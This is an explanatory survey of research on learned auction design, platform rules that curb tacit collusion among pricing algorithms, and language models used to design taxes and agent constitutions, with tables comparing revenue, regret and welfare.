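In *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (2026), You, Zhuang and colleagues checked how much regret the usual searches miss in RegretNet and three later models. ALGnet frames the learning as a game between an auctioneer and a misreporter. RegretFormer, from *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022), uses a different network architecture, and CITransNet also takes in information about the bidders and the items. Each model came with its own test for regret, which used 1,000 starting points for RegretNet, 300 for ALGnet, 100 for CITransNet and only one for RegretFormer.

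The new method first tries 1,000 possible bids for each item, keeping the bidder's other bids truthful. The gain from the best of these lies is a lower bound on the true regret, because the bidder could submit that bid. The method then combines the best lies for each item and uses the results as starting points for the usual step-by-step search.

You et al. validated the method on ALGnet auctions small enough for a computer to try every combination of bids on the grid. With five bidders and two items, exhaustive search found a regret of 0.00039 in 86 hours, and the new method found 0.00038 in nine minutes.

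They then re-examined the trained models. The table gives regret in thousandths, for values between 0 and 1:

| Bidders and items | Model | Regret under its own test | Regret found by You and colleagues | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | RegretNet | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.878 |
| 2 and 2 | ALGnet | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.880 |
| 2 and 2 | RegretFormer | 0.59 | 21.65 | 0.902 |
| 3 and 10 | RegretNet | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.54 |
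| 3 and 10 | ALGnet | 1.56 | 4.73 | 5.55 |
| 3 and 10 | RegretFormer | 5.17 | 365.80 | 6.18 |
| 5 and 10 | RegretNet | 4.72 | 5.25 | 6.76 |
| 5 and 10 | ALGnet | 2.48 | 5.19 | 6.74 |

With three bidders and ten items, ALGnet's true regret was at least three times its reported regret, and RegretFormer's was at least 70 times. CITransNet's regret rose from 0.24 to 4.82 thousandths in a separate test of the same size. A version of RegretFormer trained with a stricter limit on regret had the largest relative gap. With two bidders and two items, its reported regret was 0.04 thousandths, but You and colleagues found 18.31.

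If three bidders each value ten items between 0 and 1, the items are worth an average total of 7.5 to the bidders who value each one most. RegretFormer collects 6.18, which leaves honest bidders an average of at most 0.44 each. If its regret of 0.366 is an average per bidder, as in Dütting and colleagues' definition, the best lies would raise a bidder's gain by more than 80 per cent. The same calculation for RegretNet gives about 0.25 per cent. Most of RegretFormer's apparent advantage in revenue could therefore disappear if bidders lied.

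A more thorough version of the standard search would not have revealed the problem. When You and colleagues applied RegretNet's test, with its 1,000 starting points, to RegretFormer's auction with three bidders and ten items, they found a regret of only 10.59 thousandths. ALGnet's test, which used fewer starting points but smaller steps, found 144.02 thousandths.

RegretNet's good result also needs some caution, because every figure in the table is a lower bound on the gain from lying, and a better lie may exist. For RegretNet with ten items, the new method searched from 11 starting points, all derived from lies about single items, compared with 251 for RegretFormer, most of them random.

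### Auctions that rule out lying

Some designs are strategyproof by construction, so there is no need to search for profitable lies. The simplest is a menu for one bidder. Dütting and colleagues trained RochetNet, a network that stores up to 1,000 options, each with a probability of getting each item and a price. The bidder gets whichever option is best for them according to their bid. Since the bid doesn't affect the menu, lying can't get them a better option than telling the truth. In the five sales where the highest possible revenue is known, RochetNet came within 0.002 of it, and training took less than 10 minutes.

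With several bidders, one option is an affine maximiser. It gives each bidder i a weight wᵢ and each possible allocation a a boost c(a), and then chooses the allocation a* with the highest score:

a* = the a that maximises Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ(a) + c(a)

Each bidder pays for the effect of their presence on the rest of the score:

pᵢ = (1/wᵢ) × [max over a of (Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼvⱼ(a) + c(a)) − (Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼvⱼ(a*) + c(a*))]

Suppose Anna and Ben both have a weight of 1, and keeping the bicycle has a boost of 6. Anna's value of 8 gives the highest score, so she wins. Without her, the best score would be 6, so she pays 6 instead of the 5 she would pay in a second-price auction. If Ben's weight were 1.4, his value of 5 would count as 7, and Anna would pay 7. Boosts can therefore act as minimum prices, and weights can make a weaker bidder more competitive. Lying doesn't help, because a bidder's payoff is the highest score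 minus an amount their own bid can't change, all divided by their weight. *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (2022) uses gradient-based learning to set the weights and boosts and choose which allocations are available.

The weights and boosts stay the same whatever people bid, but the best auction may not have this form. *GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) instead extends menus to several bidders, using a network that creates each bidder's menu from the other bidders' bids alone. Any strategyproof auction can be expressed through such menus, but Anna and Ben might both choose the same item. If the auction then reduced both bidders' chances of getting that item, Anna could improve her own chances by lying, because her bid affects Ben's menu and therefore his choice.

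GemNet's training penalises menus that sell an item twice. After training, a separate program removes the remaining conflicts by going through a grid of possible values and raising prices until each bidder prefers an option that the others' choices leave available. It also adds a safety margin, based on how quickly the menus can change between grid points, to ensure that no item is sold twice for any possible bids. In the worst case, prices rise so far that a bidder buys nothing. With two bidders and two items, each of these repairs would have involved 548,866 yes-or-no variables, but Wang and colleagues found shortcuts that reduced the average to 28.

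The next table compares the revenue of several designs for values between 0 and 1. The standard designs are the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, which here amounts to a second-price auction for each item, and separate Myerson auctions. AMenuNet is a learned affine maximiser. The last column gives the better result of RegretNet and RegretFormer, whose auctions are only approximately strategyproof.

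| Bidders and items | VCG | Separate Myerson auctions | AMenuNet | GemNet | RegretNet or RegretFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0.667 | 0.833 | 0.863 | 0.878 | 0.908 |
| 2 and 5 | 1.667 | 2.083 | 2.277 | 2.310 | 2.437 |
| 3 and 3 | 1.499 | 1.592 | 1.632 | 1.675 | 1.681 |
| 3 and 5 | 2.500 | 2.657 | 2.801 | 3.124 | 2.651 |

GemNet earned between 1.5 and 11.5 per cent more than AMenuNet in these four sales. Compared with the approximately strategyproof auctions, it earned up to 5 per cent less in three of the sales and more in the fourth. Given what You and colleagues found, some of the revenue apparently lost to exact strategyproofness is probably revenue that the approximately strategyproof auctions would never collect.

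GemNet's exact guarantee covers only bidders who add up the values of separate items or who want just one item. It doesn't cover bidders for whom, say, two neighbouring plots of land are worth much more together than separately. *Advancing Differentiable Economics* (Pham, Vaze and Chin, 2025) extends the regret approach to such bidders, but its auctions are again only approximately strategyproof. Each bidder also has to value every combination of items, which means 1,023 bids for ten items. Exact guarantees would be most valuable in settings such as online advertising, where the same bidders can try out different lies many times a day.

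### Proving how good an auction is

Finding a strategyproof auction proves that its revenue is achievable, but doesn't rule out a better auction. Jiang and colleagues calculate an upper limit on strategyproof revenue by relaxing the requirement of honesty. For each possible lie, they take the bidder's gain from telling the truth minus the gain from lying, multiply it by a non-negative weight, and add the result to the revenue. In a strategyproof auction these differences are never negative, so adding them can't lower the total. The highest total across all auctions, strategyproof or not, is therefore at least as high as the best strategyproof revenue.

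If the weights are poorly chosen, that highest total is infinite, because the program can raise payments indefinitely. Jiang and colleagues use a neural network that can produce only weights for which the payments cancel out. The total is then a valid upper limit on revenue even if training stops early, and more training lowers it. For the sale of two items to one bidder, where the highest possible revenue is 0.549, the method gave a limit of 0.552.

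GemNet's revenue is within 1.8 per cent of the limit for two bidders and two items, and within 3.7 per cent for three bidders and two items. The two-bidder limit works out at about 0.894, so the 0.902 that You and colleagues report for RegretFormer is more than any strategyproof auction could earn. In one version of Yao's two-item problem, GemNet and the new upper limit both match the exact optimum of 12.740, while the revenue reported for RegretNet is 12.805. For values that aren't spread evenly over a range, the method needs a correction that is large unless the grid of values is very fine.

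*Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (Guo, Liu and Conitzer, 2026) applies formal verification to single-item auctions where bidders' values are related. For example, if one oil company values a field highly, its rivals probably do too. Myerson's method can then fail, because when Anna raises her bid, the seller learns something about Ben's value. Selling to Ben may then look more profitable, so Anna could lose the item by bidding more. Even finding an approximately optimal auction is NP-hard.

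A single-item auction can be made strategyproof if and only if a winner who raises their bid never loses as a result. Charging the winner the lowest bid that would have won then makes honesty optimal. Guo and colleagues train a very small network to imitate the Myerson-style rule, which occasionally makes mistakes. The network is too small to reproduce every detail, so it often smooths these mistakes away. An exact solver then searches all possible bids, not just a sample, for a winner who would lose by bidding more. If it finds one, the researchers add that case to the training data or start again with a new network. As a last resort, they raise the winner's price until every bid above it would win.

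The researchers tested the method on 65 distributions of values, some from consumer, financial and industrial data. In their main comparison, revenue was on average 0.26 per cent below an upper limit that no strategyproof auction can reach. A version of RegretNet made fully strategyproof with the same techniques was 2.7 per cent below that limit. But the exact check works only for very small networks. For two distributions built to be difficult, retraining from scratch for hundreds of hours never produced a nearly optimal auction, and they needed the additional training and the price repair to get one.

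## Can a platform learn rules that stop pricing algorithms from colluding?

In a strategyproof auction, no bidder gains by lying on its own, but several bidders can still learn to compete less aggressively with each other. Sellers on an online marketplace can do the same with their prices. If software sets those prices, the result can be tacit collusion, in which prices settle above the competitive level without any agreement. US law generally allows this as long as the sellers don't communicate, according to *Learning to Charge More* (2025). The marketplace may therefore be better able than a court to prevent tacit collusion, because it decides which sellers its customers see.

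### How simple sellers learn to keep prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates two sellers of similar but not identical products, each with a cost of 1 per unit. In every period, each seller chooses one of 15 prices. If the sellers cared only about the current period, each would charge about 1.47, the competitive benchmark. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92.

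Each seller uses Q-learning. It keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices the sellers might have charged in the last period and a column for every price it could charge now, which makes 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. An entry Q(s, p) estimates the total future profit from charging p after the prices s. Whenever the seller tries a price, it updates one entry:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [profit + δ × highest Q in the next row]

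Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ, usually 0.95, is the weight on the future. The seller normally charges the price with the highest entry, but sometimes picks a price at random to gather experience. These random choices become rarer over time.

With typical settings, the sellers took about 850,000 periods to settle. By then, they were earning 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that a monopolist would make over the competitive level. To find out why neither seller undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The rival cut its own price in response, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. For example, when both had settled at 1.78, the rival cut its price by about 13 per cent, and the seller that had cut first lost 3 to 4 per cent of its long-run profit. The first cut was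 unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. Sellers that had no memory of past prices, or gave little weight to the future, made only modest extra profits. With more competitors, the sellers still captured much of the extra profit, 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews work that traces some high prices to too little exploration rather than to punishment. A seller that stops experimenting early may never discover that a lower price would earn more. *Learning to Charge More* warns that tests for punishment can miss such cases. A platform rule that makes punishment harder won't help if the sellers have stopped exploring.

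Sellers may also make decisions other than pricing. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, Zhao and Berman (2025) simulated Q-learning sellers that both set prices and bid for advertising. When consumers' search costs were high, the sellers learned to keep their bids low, and the savings led to prices below the competitive level.

The field evidence is mixed too. *Who Leads and Who Collects* reports that margins at German petrol stations rose when both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. On Amazon, Zhao and Berman found lower prices where search costs and the use of algorithms were both high, which fits their simulation. Neither finding shows which algorithms the sellers used, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes that there is little evidence that Q-learning is widely used in pricing.

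### Lower prices or more choice

A platform can put pressure on prices by hiding expensive sellers, but its customers then have less choice. Consumer surplus, the benefit consumers get from their purchases minus what they pay, captures both effects. In these simulations it is:

U = μ log[Σ exp((a − pᵢ)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)]

The sum covers only the sellers on display. Product quality, a, is 2, and the value of buying nothing, a₀, is 0. μ measures how much consumers' tastes differ between products. When μ is 0.25 and both sellers charge 1.31, the surplus is 0.87. If the platform hides one seller, the surplus falls to 0.70. To make up for the missing product, the remaining seller would have to cut its price by μ log 2, or about 0.17. When μ is 0.05, so that consumers hardly care which product they get, a cut of 0.035 is enough.

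This explains why similar price cuts had opposite effects on consumer surplus in *Platform Design when Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (2020). Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest tested a rule called price-directed prominence, which in its strictest form shows every customer only the cheapest seller. With μ at 0.25, Q-learning sellers lowered their prices by 7 per cent, or about 0.12, and consumer surplus fell by about 7 per cent. With μ at 0.05, prices fell by 8 per cent, or about 0.14, and consumer surplus rose by 35 per cent.

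Their second rule rewards a low price for longer. The seller on display keeps its place in the next period unless it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. A rival that wants to punish a price cut must therefore cut its own price much further. Under this rule, consumer surplus sometimes rose by more than 75 per cent, although customers still saw only one seller. The published version, *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (2023), explains that such rules stop the algorithms from rotating demand among themselves and splitting the profits.

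A platform may also have little interest in low prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion or Competition*, Xu, Lee and Tan (2023) simulated recommendations using a model of consumers fitted to real data. Compared with showing products at random, recommendations that maximised revenue made collusion worse, while those that maximised consumers' utility lowered prices. Even then, showing more products sometimes left consumers worse off, because expensive products stayed visible and their sellers had less reason to cut prices. In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), where AI agents shop for consumers, consumer surplus fell from 0.303 to 0.191 when the platform and the sellers both learned to exploit the agents' biases. When only the sellers learned, it rose to 0.333. A learned display rule can protect consumers only if the platform trains it to raise their surplus.

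### Learning which sellers to show

Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, trained a platform with that objective. The platform uses a threshold rule, which sets a price cap τ and shows every seller that stays within it:

show seller i if pᵢ ≤ τ(p₁, p₂)

The cap can be fixed or depend on the prices both sellers just posted. Brero and colleagues prove that a fixed cap slightly above the sellers' cost brings consumer surplus close to its maximum in the only equilibrium. All sellers remain visible, so consumers don't lose variety. However, the platform has to know the cost, and if costs rise above the cap, no seller can make a profit.

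The researchers used the Stackelberg POMDP method, in which the platform is rewarded after the sellers adapt to its rule. To save computing time, they gave the sellers only five prices, from 0.95 to 2.10. Over ten runs, both kinds of cap brought consumer surplus close to the maximum of about 0.94. The platform showed both sellers, and both charged the lowest price above their cost. The caps clearly beat no intervention and the two rules from Johnson and colleagues. When the platform and the sellers instead learned at the same time, the resulting rules did no better than the stronger of the two Johnson rules.

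The comparison slightly favours the learned caps. Brero and colleagues let the sellers settle fully under the hand-made rules, but gave them only 50,000 steps to adapt during the platform's training. After those steps, the sellers still chose about 60 per cent of their prices at random, and the researchers switched this off before measuring the result. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out that sellers can't learn to collude with a rival that prices at random, because such a rival never punishes a price cut. The platform therefore trained against sellers that had had little chance to learn collusion. This probably matters little for the fixed cap, which leaves only one profitable price and so nothing to collude over.

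During this training, the platform's critic, the network that estimates future reward, had access to the sellers' tables and how often they explored. A real platform would not have this information. Brero and colleagues repeated the training without it, and also let the sellers keep updating their tables while the platform collected its reward. The platform still learned the best rules. The researchers suggest that the extra information was unnecessary because the cap alone is enough to predict the outcome. The platform also succeeded with a reward based only on prices and the number of sellers on display, which it could calculate without knowing product quality. This training, which the paper calls "in the wild", took place entirely in simulation.

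The platform had to keep its rule constant while the sellers adapted. When it chose caps at random within an episode, the sellers couldn't learn how to respond, and the final rules did no better than the hand-made ones.

Changing the sellers' costs after training made the test harder. With costs of 1.38 or 1.67 instead of 1, the fixed cap produced a consumer surplus of zero because neither seller could profit under it. Brero and colleagues then changed the training so that the sellers had a 40 per cent chance of posting random prices at each reward step. The price-dependent cap learned to admit sellers with higher prices, and it performed much better at the new costs while still limiting collusion at the original one. This training did not help the fixed cap, because no single cap suits all these costs.

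The researchers also let each seller restart its exploration at random moments, on average once per episode. The platform still came close to the maximum surplus, but the sellers did not explore during the platform's reward phase, and the evaluation episodes had no restarts. All the sellers were Q-learners, so the test varied when they learned but not which learning algorithm they used.

### When the platform does not know the costs

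In their October 2026 paper, Gerstgrasser and colleagues include uncertainty about costs in the training. Both sellers have a cost of either 1.0 or 1.5, with equal probability. They know which it is, but the platform sees only their prices. The sellers again choose from 15 prices. They learn until their strategies have stayed the same for 100,000 rounds, which removes the earlier problem of half-trained sellers.

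The researchers compared the learned rules with two simpler ones. The first is the best of the 15 possible fixed caps, 1.55, which is the lowest available price above the higher cost. It keeps the market open in both cases, but low-cost sellers also charge 1.55. The second is a hand-written "clipped-minimum" rule:

τ = min{1.55, max{1.31, min(p₁, p₂)}}

If both sellers charge 1.31 or less, the platform shows both. If at least one charges more, it shows only the cheaper seller, or both if their prices are equal. It shows neither if both charge more than 1.55. When low-cost sellers both charge 1.31, each earns 0.152 per round. A seller that cuts its price to 1.24 attracts more customers but earns only 0.133, and one that raises its price is not shown. High-cost sellers can make a profit within the 1.55 cap only by charging exactly 1.55. The rule therefore favors a price of 1.31 when costs are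 low and 1.55 when they are high, even though the platform doesn't observe costs.

The table gives the consumer surplus under each rule with new simulated sellers:

| Rule | Cost 1.0 | Cost 1.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed cap | 0.6431 | 0.6431 | 0.6431 |
| Clipped minimum | 0.8280 | 0.6431 | 0.7356 |
| Learned rules, mean of 25 runs | 0.8047 | 0.5897 | 0.6972 |
| Learned rules, median | 0.8429 | 0.6431 | 0.7430 |
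| Random search, selected rule | 0.5144 | 0.4129 | 0.4636 |

On average, the learned rules scored 8.4 per cent higher than the best fixed cap but about 5 per cent lower than the clipped-minimum rule. Their median was slightly higher than the clipped rule's score. Five of the 25 runs pulled down the mean, scoring between 0.538 and 0.579, far below the fixed cap. The other 20 scored between 0.646 and 0.755.

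A platform could train many rules and keep the one that does best in a separate test. The rule that Gerstgrasser and colleagues picked this way scored 0.7550, more than the clipped rule. But each training run tried 10,000 rules, while the researchers checked just 120 combinations of bounds to find a clipped rule that scored within 3 per cent of the best learned rule. Somebody first had to think of a suitable form for the rule, though. Without that insight, learning was far more useful than chance, since a random search that also tried 10,000 rules scored well below the fixed cap.

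### Steering sellers while they explore

If the sellers considered only one round at a time, the clipped rule would have a single equilibrium at each cost, with both charging 1.31 when their costs are low and 1.55 when they are high. Q-learning sellers don't always reach the low-cost equilibrium. In 25 tests with low-cost sellers, 20 ended with both charging 1.31, two with both charging 1.47 and three with both charging 1.55. Under the best learned rule, all 25 ended at 1.31. High-cost sellers always ended at 1.55 under either rule, so the learned rule's whole advantage comes from the low-cost tests.

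The two rules make identical decisions whenever the sellers charge the same price, as they do in all of these final outcomes. The rules differ at 70 of the 210 combinations of unequal prices. Sellers that explore at random charge different prices 14 times out of 15, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues point out that these 70 differences change the profits the sellers earn while exploring.

The profit formula shows how this could matter. Suppose a low-cost seller faces a rival that picks its price at random, as happens early in training. Under the clipped rule, the seller earns an average of 0.233 per round by charging 1.31, 0.239 by charging 1.47 and 0.237 by charging 1.55. The two higher prices earn more here because a random rival often charges even more, which leaves the seller alone on display. The five failed tests ended at these two prices.

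A small change to the rule would make 1.31 the most profitable price against such a rival. If the platform showed neither seller when one charged 1.47 or 1.55 and the other 2.10, the average profit would fall to 0.211 at 1.47 and 0.206 at 1.55, but stay at 0.233 at 1.31. Sellers would rarely reach those two combinations after they had settled, so the change would do almost no harm to consumers in the long run. A platform trained against learning sellers can find adjustments like this, which would not show up in an analysis of the final equilibrium alone.

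The same adjustments may be useless or harmful against sellers that learn differently. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* studies soft actor-critic sellers, a more advanced kind of RL agent that accounts for how close prices are to one another instead of treating each table entry separately. In some runs, they learned to collude much faster than Q-learners. Such sellers might learn different things from the same 70 combinations, or spend less time exploring them. Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave open whether the learned rule would keep its advantage against other algorithms. How the sellers learn doesn't change the clipped rule's one-round equilibria, but it does affect whether the sellers reach them.

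## What happens when language models write the rules?

The clipped-minimum rule for the marketplace fits on one line, but a person had to think of it before anyone could test it. A large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, can also propose rules, as formulas, program code or ordinary sentences. A designer can calculate how a tiny increase in a tax affects revenue, but a sentence can't change by a tiny amount, so there is no gradient to follow.

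A language model designs rules by proposing and testing them. Its prompt describes the problem and lists the rules tried so far with their scores. The model writes a new set of rules, the simulated participants adapt to it, and the program adds the outcome to the prompt before requesting the next proposal. At the end, the program keeps the rules that scored best. The model's parameters don't change, so everything it learns during the process is in the prompt.

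The feedback can contain more than a score. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, propose a loop in which one model writes the rules and another looks for loopholes. A third explains which wording allowed each successful attack and suggests an edit. They call this explanation a "semantic gradient" because it indicates which way to revise the rules, though it involves no calculus. Each revision must also hold up about as well as the previous rules against an archive of old attacks, so that closing one loophole doesn't reopen another. The loop is only a proposal, and there are no results to show how much the explanations add to plain scores.

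### Fewer trials than reinforcement learning

*Large Legislative Models* (Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model as the designer and RL agents as the participants. In one simulation, Harvest, seven agents pick apples, which grow back only if enough remain nearby. The designer sets a three-tier tax on picking. In Clean Up, apples stop growing unless some agents leave the orchard to clean a river, and the designer sets rewards for picking, for cleaning and for everything else. The third simulation is a version of Escape Room in which the lever that opens the door varies, and the best possible payoff is 28.

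The researchers compared two language models with the AI Economist's method and with simpler search methods. One of these, ε-greedy, mostly repeats the best setting found so far and sometimes tries another at random. Another, UCB, favours settings it has rarely tried. The table shows how many simulation steps each method needed to settle, and the designer's payoff at that point:

| Designer | Harvest: steps | Payoff | Clean Up: steps | Payoff | Escape Room: steps | Payoff |
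|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36,000 | 46.4 | 90,000 | 35.6 | 32 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 51,000 | 44.4 | 89,000 | 39.2 | 34 | 24.4 |
| AI Economist | 984,000 | 44.7 | 2,465,000 | 43.9 | 5,050 | 23.5 |
| ε-greedy | 587,000 | 44.0 | 2,003,000 | 38.2 | 4,840 | 24.0 |
| UCB | 1,574,000 | 47.5 | did not settle | 25.9 | 4,301 | 26.4 |

In Harvest, each proposal by a language model was tested for three episodes of 1,000 steps, and GPT-4o mini needed about 12 proposals. The AI Economist's method tested each proposal for one episode and needed nearly 1,000 proposals. These counts leave out the steps in which participants adapted to the rules, but Gasztowtt and colleagues found the same overall pattern when they included them.

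Much of the saving comes from the models' prior knowledge. When the researchers removed the description of the task and asked only for numbers that would maximise an unknown function, both models did significantly worse in all three simulations.

Prior knowledge can also hold a model back, as in Clean Up, where the designer has to reward agents generously for cleaning, which produces no apples directly. The AI Economist's method settled on a cleaning reward of about 2.75. Gemini settled on about 2.0, and its final payoff was 11 per cent lower. The language models tended to avoid extreme values and make small changes to earlier proposals, which could keep them from finding better ones.

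MetaGrad, the meta-gradient method, failed to settle on good rules in any of the three simulations. But its participants had only one episode to adapt to each change, because calculating slopes through a longer adaptation would have taken too much computation and memory. The comparison is therefore little evidence of how well MetaGrad would do if they had longer to adapt.

Gasztowtt and colleagues also blanked out everything the AI Economist's tax designer observes in Gather-Trade-Build, and its performance stayed the same over three runs. A fixed tax schedule of seven numbers would apparently have done as well there as one that responds to the economy each year, yet the RL designer was searching through thousands of network weights.

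### A hundred workers and a tax designer

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a language model for the participants too. A hundred workers and one tax designer all ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters. Each worker had a skill level drawn from US census data and a persona, such as a 32-year-old entrepreneur who regards higher taxes as a punishment for success. Workers chose to work between 0 and 100 hours a week. Once per tax year, the designer could move the rate in each bracket by up to 20 percentage points, and the program shared the revenue equally. The objective divided each worker's utility by their income before adding up the results, so poorer workers counted for more.

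The program gave the workers hints about how to adapt. If a worker had cut its hours and its utility had fallen, for example, the next prompt said that its labour was too low and needed to increase. Some of the adaptation therefore came from these hints and not from the persona. In one version of the simulation, the model also judged whether each worker was satisfied with the taxes, and dissatisfied workers lost utility. The entrepreneur was satisfied when it could keep 68 per cent of its next dollar, because its persona set a minimum of 65 per cent. Real entrepreneurs may behave quite differently, just as language models may be poor substitutes for human bidders.

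The length of the tax year made a large difference:

| Steps per tax year | Welfare, as a share of the estimated optimum |
|---|---|
| 8 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 90.0% |

The designer had between about 23 and 47 tax years in each of these runs, and the runs with short years did not have the fewest. The short years did badly because the feedback was poor. Workers needed about 120 steps to settle after a tax change, so a designer that acted every 8 steps judged its taxes when workers had barely begun to respond. The same mistake would lead the designer in the labour-tax example to reverse a good tax cut.

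The wording of the designer's prompt mattered about as much. One sentence encouraged the designer to try varied rates, and another encouraged it to settle on the rates that had worked best. With both sentences, it reached 84.9 per cent of the optimum. Without the first it reached 77.9 per cent, and without the second only 63.0 per cent.

Karten and colleagues are inconsistent about how their language model's taxes compare with those set by the Saez formula. They claim higher welfare than under Saez taxes in their abstract and similar welfare in their introduction. Their numbers suggest welfare close to, but below, the Saez level. With seven brackets and workers who could be dissatisfied, welfare was 93 per cent higher under the language model's taxes than under the US schedule, and 114 per cent higher under the Saez taxes. The Saez taxes also did better in the other comparison they report,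 which used three brackets and workers who followed a standard utility formula. Overall, Karten and colleagues put the language model within 10 to 35 per cent of the Saez optimum.

However, these Saez taxes were built on the language model's own results. In the seven-bracket case, the researchers couldn't estimate a single elasticity, so they tried a grid of small changes to the tax schedule and kept the best one. In the three-bracket case, they used the formula, but with an elasticity estimated around the language model's schedule. The comparison shows that the language model found a good region of tax schedules but not the best schedule in it. It doesn't show how well the formula would have done without the language model's results. The large gains over the US schedule are even weaker evidence, since nobody designed that schedule to maximise this objective.

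In another variant, workers voted at the end of each tax year on whether to keep the designer or replace it with a challenger, after reading each candidate's platform. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other, and the third ended up with about 25 per cent less utility. With a hundred workers, the leader changed almost every year. Welfare jumped when a good policy happened to win and drifted when a poor one did. Karten and colleagues conclude that elections can do better than the best fixed tax. But they illustrate this with a single run, and a few high peaks don't establish that average welfare was higher.

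### Evolving a constitution

In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) searched for rules written as sentences, whereas a language model that sets taxes is still choosing numbers. Their constitution is a prioritized list of instructions that the program inserts into every agent's prompt.

Six agents in two teams live on a small grid for 40 turns, gather wood, stone and gems, and deposit them in team projects. They can also send messages, steal and attack. Every ten turns, the program eliminates the agent that has deposited least. The score for a constitution is:

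S = max(0, 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C)

P is the share of projects completed, V is the share of agents still alive at the end, and C is the frequency of attacks and thefts. Four of the six agents always die, so V can't exceed a third and S can't exceed 0.6.

The search imitates evolution. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, receives an existing constitution with its score, productivity and conflict rate, and writes an improved version. The prompt includes instructions to consider whether the rules are specific enough, whether their order is right and whether agents are wasting turns. The program tests each new version in two games. Better constitutions are more likely to be chosen for further revision, but some choices are random to keep the search varied. Three populations evolve separately, except that every five rounds the best fifth of each moves to a neighbouring one.

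The search started from rules that encouraged sabotage and hoarding and scored 0. It dropped the aggression in the first round and reached 0.254 by round 11. In round 23 it found a rule called "Deposit First", which requires an agent carrying anything its team needs to deposit it immediately, and the score rose to 0.577. The final constitution has seven rules, including this one. Others direct agents towards the resource their team lacks most, limit broadcasts to rich finds, and forbid attacks except in self-defence. The constitution averaged 0.556 over ten games, two of which came from the search itself.

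Agents told to be helpful, harmless and honest averaged only 0.249. They spent 62 per cent of their actions on messages and other social actions, compared with 0.9 per cent under the evolved rules. One agent carrying wood announced its find instead of depositing the wood. Under the evolved rules, agents could predict what their teammates would do and had little need to ask.

The human-designed rules that Kumar and colleagues say they beat by 123 per cent were three general maxims not written for this game. A constitution that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from a description of the game is a harder test, and it scored 0.332. Kumar and colleagues say that Claude knew the objective, but the prompt they print doesn't include the scoring formula and describes the game as having no explicit winner. Claude also had only one attempt and no feedback. Rules written by a person who could watch a few games and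 revise them would be a better baseline than either.

The productivity figures are also hard to reconcile with the game as described. Agents under the evolved rules completed 91 per cent of the projects, which would take about 270 units of material. Because some agents are eliminated, the group has only 180 turns in total, and an agent can gather at most one unit per turn. The program may measure completion on another scale, so the ranking of the constitutions is more reliable than the percentages.

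Results also varied between searches. Three searches with a single population reached 0.255, 0.364 and 0.536, and the worst got stuck on rules that had agents talking most of the time. Two searches with three populations reached 0.530 and 0.577.

### Rules that agents vote on

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026), by a partly overlapping team, then compared evolved rules with rules the agents made for themselves. It used the same model and scoring formula in three settings: a longer version of the grid game, a trading game in which agents with private goals exchange goods, and a public goods game. In the public goods game, each agent receives 10 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a pool, which grows by half and is split equally among all agents still alive. Agents can also pay one token to take three from another agent.

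In the self-governing groups, each agent could propose up to two changes to the rules every ten turns, and a majority vote decided. The researchers call this deliberation, but they had switched off the debate stage, so agents went straight from proposals to votes. The evolved rules came from a search before the games and stayed fixed. The table gives average scores over ten games, including public goods games in which the researchers changed the pool's multiplier but kept the evolved rules:

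| Setting | No rules | Rules by vote | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid game | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |
| Public goods, pool × 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| Public goods, pool × 1 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| Public goods, pool × 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

Evolved rules were clearly best in the grid game and the original public goods game. Neither kind of rule helped in trading, where a good offer depends on what the other trader wants.

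With a multiplier of 0.75, the evolved rules went from best to worst. They required everyone to contribute all 10 tokens, which now returned only 7.5 to each agent. Their score hardly moved because it measures wealth relative to full contribution at the same multiplier, so full obedience always gives 0.475. Agents who voted on their own rules could see the new multiplier and did better by keeping more of their tokens.

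No group invented punishment in any of the 30 self-governing games, which is the finding Niranjani and colleagues stress most. They suggest that a group is reluctant to authorise sanctions against its own members. The evolved public goods rules, by contrast, told agents to spend one token on punishing someone who had contributed less than the maximum.

Punishment here means an agent paying to make another agent worse off. The groups did adopt other penalties in 29 of the 30 games, such as a 5 per cent cut for contributing too little. The program did not enforce these penalties, so they depended on agents choosing to comply. Only the public goods game let agents pay to punish each other, so just ten games gave them the chance to vote for the exact measure that the search found.

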